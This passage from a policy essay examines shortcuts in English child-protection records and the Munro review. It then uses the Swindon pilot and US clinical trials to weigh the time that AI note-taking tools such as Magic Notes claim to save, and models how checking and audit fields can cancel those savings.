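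Despite all this work, the records still had large gaps. In a sample of 3,000 documents, the social worker's name, the reason for the referral, and whether the client knew about the referral were missing at least a third of the time. More than one in six contact and initial assessment records were duplicates. Social workers also said that the courts did not accept the forms, which was a serious failing because the system was meant to make their work easier to examine.

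### The shortcuts workers took

Wastell and colleagues began observing 15 initial assessment teams in five councils in 2007. They spent about 240 days with the teams, read case files, and held 60 interviews and ten focus groups. Because they watched people at work, they could see shortcuts that staff would be unlikely to record.

| What the record showed | What could lie behind it |
|---|---|
| Assessment completed within seven days | The worker had logged it as complete to meet the target and was still gathering information |
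| Child seen: yes | A teacher had seen the child, which one manager suggested was enough for a "yes" |
| Middle pages blank | The worker thought them irrelevant or had no time to find out |
| Similar descriptions of several siblings | The worker had written one general account to fit them all |
| No further action | The team had dozens of contacts to clear by the end of the day |

Staff skipped the middle of the form so often that they had a name for it, "front and back-ing". Some busy teams still treated anonymous callers as malicious, the same assumption that had failed Victoria Climbié. Researchers heard that teams routinely closed referrals about children over 13 because they assumed children that age were resilient. One council sent parents a letter after the first and second reports of domestic violence and visited only after the third.

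The system also made honest recording harder. It locked entries after 24 hours, and workers then needed special permission to correct them. They might ask for it if a note was in the wrong child's file, but it wasn't worth the trouble just to make the wording clearer. White quotes a team manager who complained that there was no box to explain a missed deadline. The system counted an assessment as a failure if it was late because a family repeatedly refused to open the door, but as a success if a worker had closed it too early.

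Broadhurst, Wastell and colleagues blame the shortcuts on rigid timescales and excessive audit requirements. That is probably right for the missing pages and false completion dates, but the number of referrals must also have mattered. A team with more cases than it can handle will take shortcuts on paper forms too, and teams with fewer referrals and more staff coped better with the same software. Wastell and colleagues describe their own tone as deliberately polemical. They don't report how often each shortcut occurred or link any shortcut to harm to a particular child.

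### More text, less evidence

Suppose a worker visits three siblings and has an hour to complete three ten-page forms. The quickest way is to write one description vague enough to fit all three children and paste it into each file. The council then has 30 pages with little more information than one short note. If the third file says the child "presented as settled", a later reader can't tell whether the worker noticed this about that child or about a sibling.

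Stock text also makes the careful entries less useful. A worker who did find all three children settled would have written much the same thing, so the reader cannot pick out that worker's file. Managers who notice thin records may respond by adding another compulsory field, which takes more time and produces more stock text. Munro thought child protection had often followed this pattern, with each new problem leading to more rules from the centre.

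The 24-hour lock stopped anyone from quietly rewriting an old entry, but it also preserved mistakes that workers knew about. A better tamper-evident log lets staff correct an entry at any time, keeps the earlier version and records who made the change.

AI removes much of the time pressure behind these shortcuts, since a language model can fill twenty boxes in seconds. But it could also make the form harder to interpret. A blank box under "self-care skills" at least suggests that nobody looked into the subject. An AI note-taker might fill that box with a fluent sentence based on a passing remark, and the form would look complete. Councils should probably tell suppliers to have the tool leave a section blank if the conversation didn't cover it.

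### What Munro recommended

Munro (2011) concluded in the final report of *The Munro Review of Child Protection* that child protection focused so heavily on procedures and recording that it neglected the skills needed to help families. She recommended that the government abolish the distinction between initial and core assessments, remove their deadlines, and stop prescribing national assessment forms and IT systems. Councils would still have to help children promptly, but would look at the whole process rather than one early stage.

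Munro wrote that the centrality of recording to protecting children "cannot be over-estimated". She thought new systems should preserve the story of a child and family, which the ICS had broken up into boxes. When the needs of frontline staff conflicted with the demand for management statistics, she thought the frontline should normally come first. The government had already dropped the requirement to use the ICS, but most councils' software still followed the old design.

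Munro's review doesn't fully confirm the ethnographic research, because the two involved some of the same people. White belonged to the review's reference group and, with Wastell, to its IT group. Munro also had more than 450 submissions and a survey with about 550 responses, although people with complaints are more likely to reply. Laming's 2009 progress report is harder to dismiss, because his own inquiry had prompted many of the reforms. He reported that many contributors thought a "tick-box" recording system was compromising professional judgement.

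Some of these figures should be read with caution. Local Government Lawyer's *Munro criticises 'tickbox' child protection regime, but recommends retention of inspections* quotes the Local Government Association as saying that social workers spent 13% of their time on a first assessment with the family and 87% on paperwork and recording. These add up to 100%, which leaves no time for driving to the house or telephoning the school, so either the 87% includes such work or the survey left it out.

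Munro also described how small teams in Hackney, London, shared their cases and had a coordinator do all the data entry. The whole team knew each family and discussed every case weekly, whereas Wastell and colleagues found that in some busy teams, students wrote up cases they knew nothing about. An evaluation found that Hackney's social workers spent more time with families. But Hackney had changed its staffing, training and methods at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to the coordinator alone.

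### Swindon's 63%

In promoting England's November 2026 guidance on AI, the Department of Health and Social Care cited a Swindon pilot of Magic Notes that had reportedly cut administrative time by 63%. If councils can save that much time, they have time for a good deal of extra recording.

Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024) describes a small pilot in which 19 social workers and one support officer used the tool in 184 meetings, about nine each, from April to July 2024. The average time to write up an assessment under the Care Act, England's main law on adult social care, fell by 62.5%, from four hours to an hour and a half. The headline therefore probably refers to writing up assessments, not everything workers would call admin. The BBC's *AI software a 'game changer' for social workers* also reported the figure as time spent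 compiling assessments.

Swindon Borough Council measured baseline times, surveyed the practitioners and produced the evaluation itself, according to Socitm's *Magic Notes for adult social care*. Beam's *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers* calls the evaluation "independent", which is an overstatement because the council was Beam's customer. Beam also says write-ups used to take "up to" four hours, while the council gives four hours as the average. If four hours was the maximum, the average saving was smaller than it appears.

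None of these accounts mentions a comparison group of workers without the tool or specifies whether the hour and a half includes checking the draft against the transcript or recording. Checking time could matter a lot, because the Ada Lovelace Institute found that some workers checked for two minutes and others went through every line.

The conversations also got shorter, from 90 minutes to 35 (30 in the government's announcement). Workers no longer had to stop to take notes, but that can hardly explain a 55-minute difference. They may have used the tool for simpler cases, which would have been quicker to write up anyway. Or they may have covered less, which would be a bad way to save time when assessing someone's needs.

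The pilot is still decent evidence that staff liked the tool and it saved some of them time. A dyslexic worker said it reduced anxiety and confusion, a benefit that an average can hide. Other councils also report large savings. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* reports that practitioners in a 20-person pilot estimated they saved around 11 hours a week. These are workers' own estimates, though, and American research gives reason to be wary of them.

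### Trials in American clinics

The best evidence on time comes from doctors. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors in California to one of two AI note-takers or to their usual way of working. Over two months, the electronic record system logged how long each doctor spent in the notes. Nabla reduced that time by 9.5% compared with the control group, while Microsoft's DAX Copilot made no statistically significant difference.

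Doctors using Nabla cut their time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Doctors in the control group, who had no new tool, also got faster, by 18 seconds. A before-and-after comparison like Swindon's would have put Nabla's saving at 41 seconds, but the difference between the groups was 23 seconds.

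The average also covers all visits, though the doctors used the tools in only about 30% of them. If the whole 23-second saving came from those visits, Nabla saved about 78 seconds per use. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reported a similar saving of 73 seconds per patient, although that study wasn't randomised.

A second trial, in Wisconsin, found a larger effect. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that researchers randomly divided 66 clinicians into three waves. Documentation time fell by 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Afshar and Baumann (2026) disclose in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the supplier didn't fund the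 trial. In a post republished by OncoDaily, Karandeep Singh, who runs health AI at UC San Diego Health, put the savings in the two trials at 7 to 22 minutes a day and warned that some of these figures might be too high because of how the record system measures time.

People's impressions of the time saved can be much larger than the measured savings. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians reported saving hours each week outside clinic time. The system's data showed that the heavier users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or just over an hour in a five-day week. The two measures cover slightly different things, but the gap suggests treating Somerset's 11 hours as an impression until someone measures the saving.

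A large percentage cut in documentation time can also save little time overall. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation of family doctors' appointments, documentation time fell by 69%, more than in Swindon. But the whole appointment, including the extra reviewing and editing, was not significantly shorter.

None of this shows that Swindon's figure is wrong. A tool could save far more time on a care assessment that takes four hours than on a doctor's note that takes four and a half minutes. But a council could get a better answer by introducing the tool in stages to randomly chosen groups of staff, as in Wisconsin, until everyone has it, and comparing those who have it with those still waiting. The council would need to time the checking as well as the writing.

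### Where the saving disappears

A hypothetical team shows how checking and extra fields use up the time that AI saves. The assumptions are:

- ten workers each write six AI-assisted notes a week, 60 in all;
- the tool saves 30 minutes of writing per note, before any checking;
- each visit lasts an hour, so its transcript takes 36 minutes to read;
- the audit fields that need a person take five minutes per note.

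With 60 notes a week, one minute per note is one hour a week for the team.

| How the worker checks the draft | Checking | Audit fields | Team's weekly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skims the summary | 2 minutes | None | Saves 28 hours |
| Skims the summary | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | Saves 23 hours |
| Compares important passages with the transcript | 12 minutes | 5 minutes | Saves 13 hours |
| Reads the whole transcript | 36 minutes | 5 minutes | Loses 11 hours |

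The saving disappears when checking and filling in audit fields together take 30 minutes. If the fields take five minutes, the worker has 25 minutes for checking, enough to read the transcript of a 42-minute visit. For a longer visit, reading the full transcript and filling in the fields takes more time than the tool saves.

Filling in audit fields can also use up the time AI saves. If a worker spends 12 minutes comparing the important passages and more than 18 minutes on audit fields, the team would be better off writing its notes by hand. Five minutes on audit fields would still leave a saving, but something like the ICS form would not.

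The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If the tool saves two and a half hours on a Care Act assessment, as Swindon reported, the worker could read the transcript of an hour's conversation, complete the fields and still save 109 minutes. If it saves 73 seconds, as in the emergency department, answering a single extra question could take up all the time saved. A council should therefore measure the saving for each kind of document before deciding how much workers should record about it.

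It also matters when managers decide how to use the saved time. Suppose a manager runs a pilot in which everyone skims, sees a saving of 28 hours, and books 28 hours of extra visits. The workers must now keep skimming to meet their targets. If the manager had waited until the team was checking properly, the saving would have been 13 hours.

### Three ways to cut the burden

Agencies can reduce workers' recording by letting software do more of it, by asking for full records only when a decision has serious consequences, or by checking a sample of cases closely. Each option leaves a different gap for an investigator. The times below are for the same hypothetical team.

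| Method | Staff time per week | Question it could leave unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Software saves drafts, edits, versions and times | Almost none | Did the worker compare the draft with what the client said, and why did they decide as they did? |
| Workers complete the audit fields for only the ten most consequential notes | 50 minutes, instead of 5 hours for all 60 | What did the worker check in an ordinary note that later turned out to matter? |
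| A reviewer compares three of the 60 notes with their transcripts, at 40 minutes each | 2 hours | What went wrong in one of the other 57? |

Automatic capture gives the most benefit for the effort, and a council should use it for every note. But it works only if the captured material is kept together. Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes* describes the same weakness found in Dumfries and Galloway: staff copy or download the edited text into the case system, so the software's first draft may stay with the supplier. Automatic capture also can't record a worker's thinking.

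Requiring fuller records for consequential decisions fits the calculation above, because long assessments probably offer the largest time savings and often lead to the most serious decisions. A sensible rule would require written reasons when staff reduce someone's support, seek to remove a child, or reject a safeguarding concern. Rejected concerns belong on this list, even though closing a referral looks like a minor administrative step, because many of the risky shortcuts in the ICS research were ways of closing cases quickly.

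Nobody knows in advance which notes will matter. Ruth's March note was routine until an assessor used it in August to set her hours. The council could require the fuller record when someone relies on a note. The assessor would then have to state which answers came from the old note and whether Ruth had confirmed them. This takes a minute or two, and the person about to use the information does the work. It would not show what the March worker had checked, but it might prompt the assessor to ask Ruth about the stairs.

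Sample audits are better at finding patterns than at explaining individual cases. Ruth's note would have had a one in 20 chance of selection, but over a year the reviewer would examine 156 notes and might well notice that the template kept leaving out help from relatives. Auditors can also speak to the worker. Swindon Borough Council's *Swindon Practice Evaluation Audit Tool* (2025), a form for its children's services, has a space for the auditor to name the practitioner they spoke to, or to explain why they couldn't. A worker may still remember their reasons in the week after closing a case, but is much less likely to after two years.

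The three methods work best together. Software would save the drafts and edits for every note, workers would write reasons for the serious decisions, and a reviewer would check a few cases each week. On these assumptions, the writing and reviewing would take the team just under three hours a week, compared with five hours to complete every audit field on every note. The reviewer should also look for fields where workers enter the same phrase nearly every time and which nobody has used to answer a complaint or correct a mistake. The council should delete those fields.
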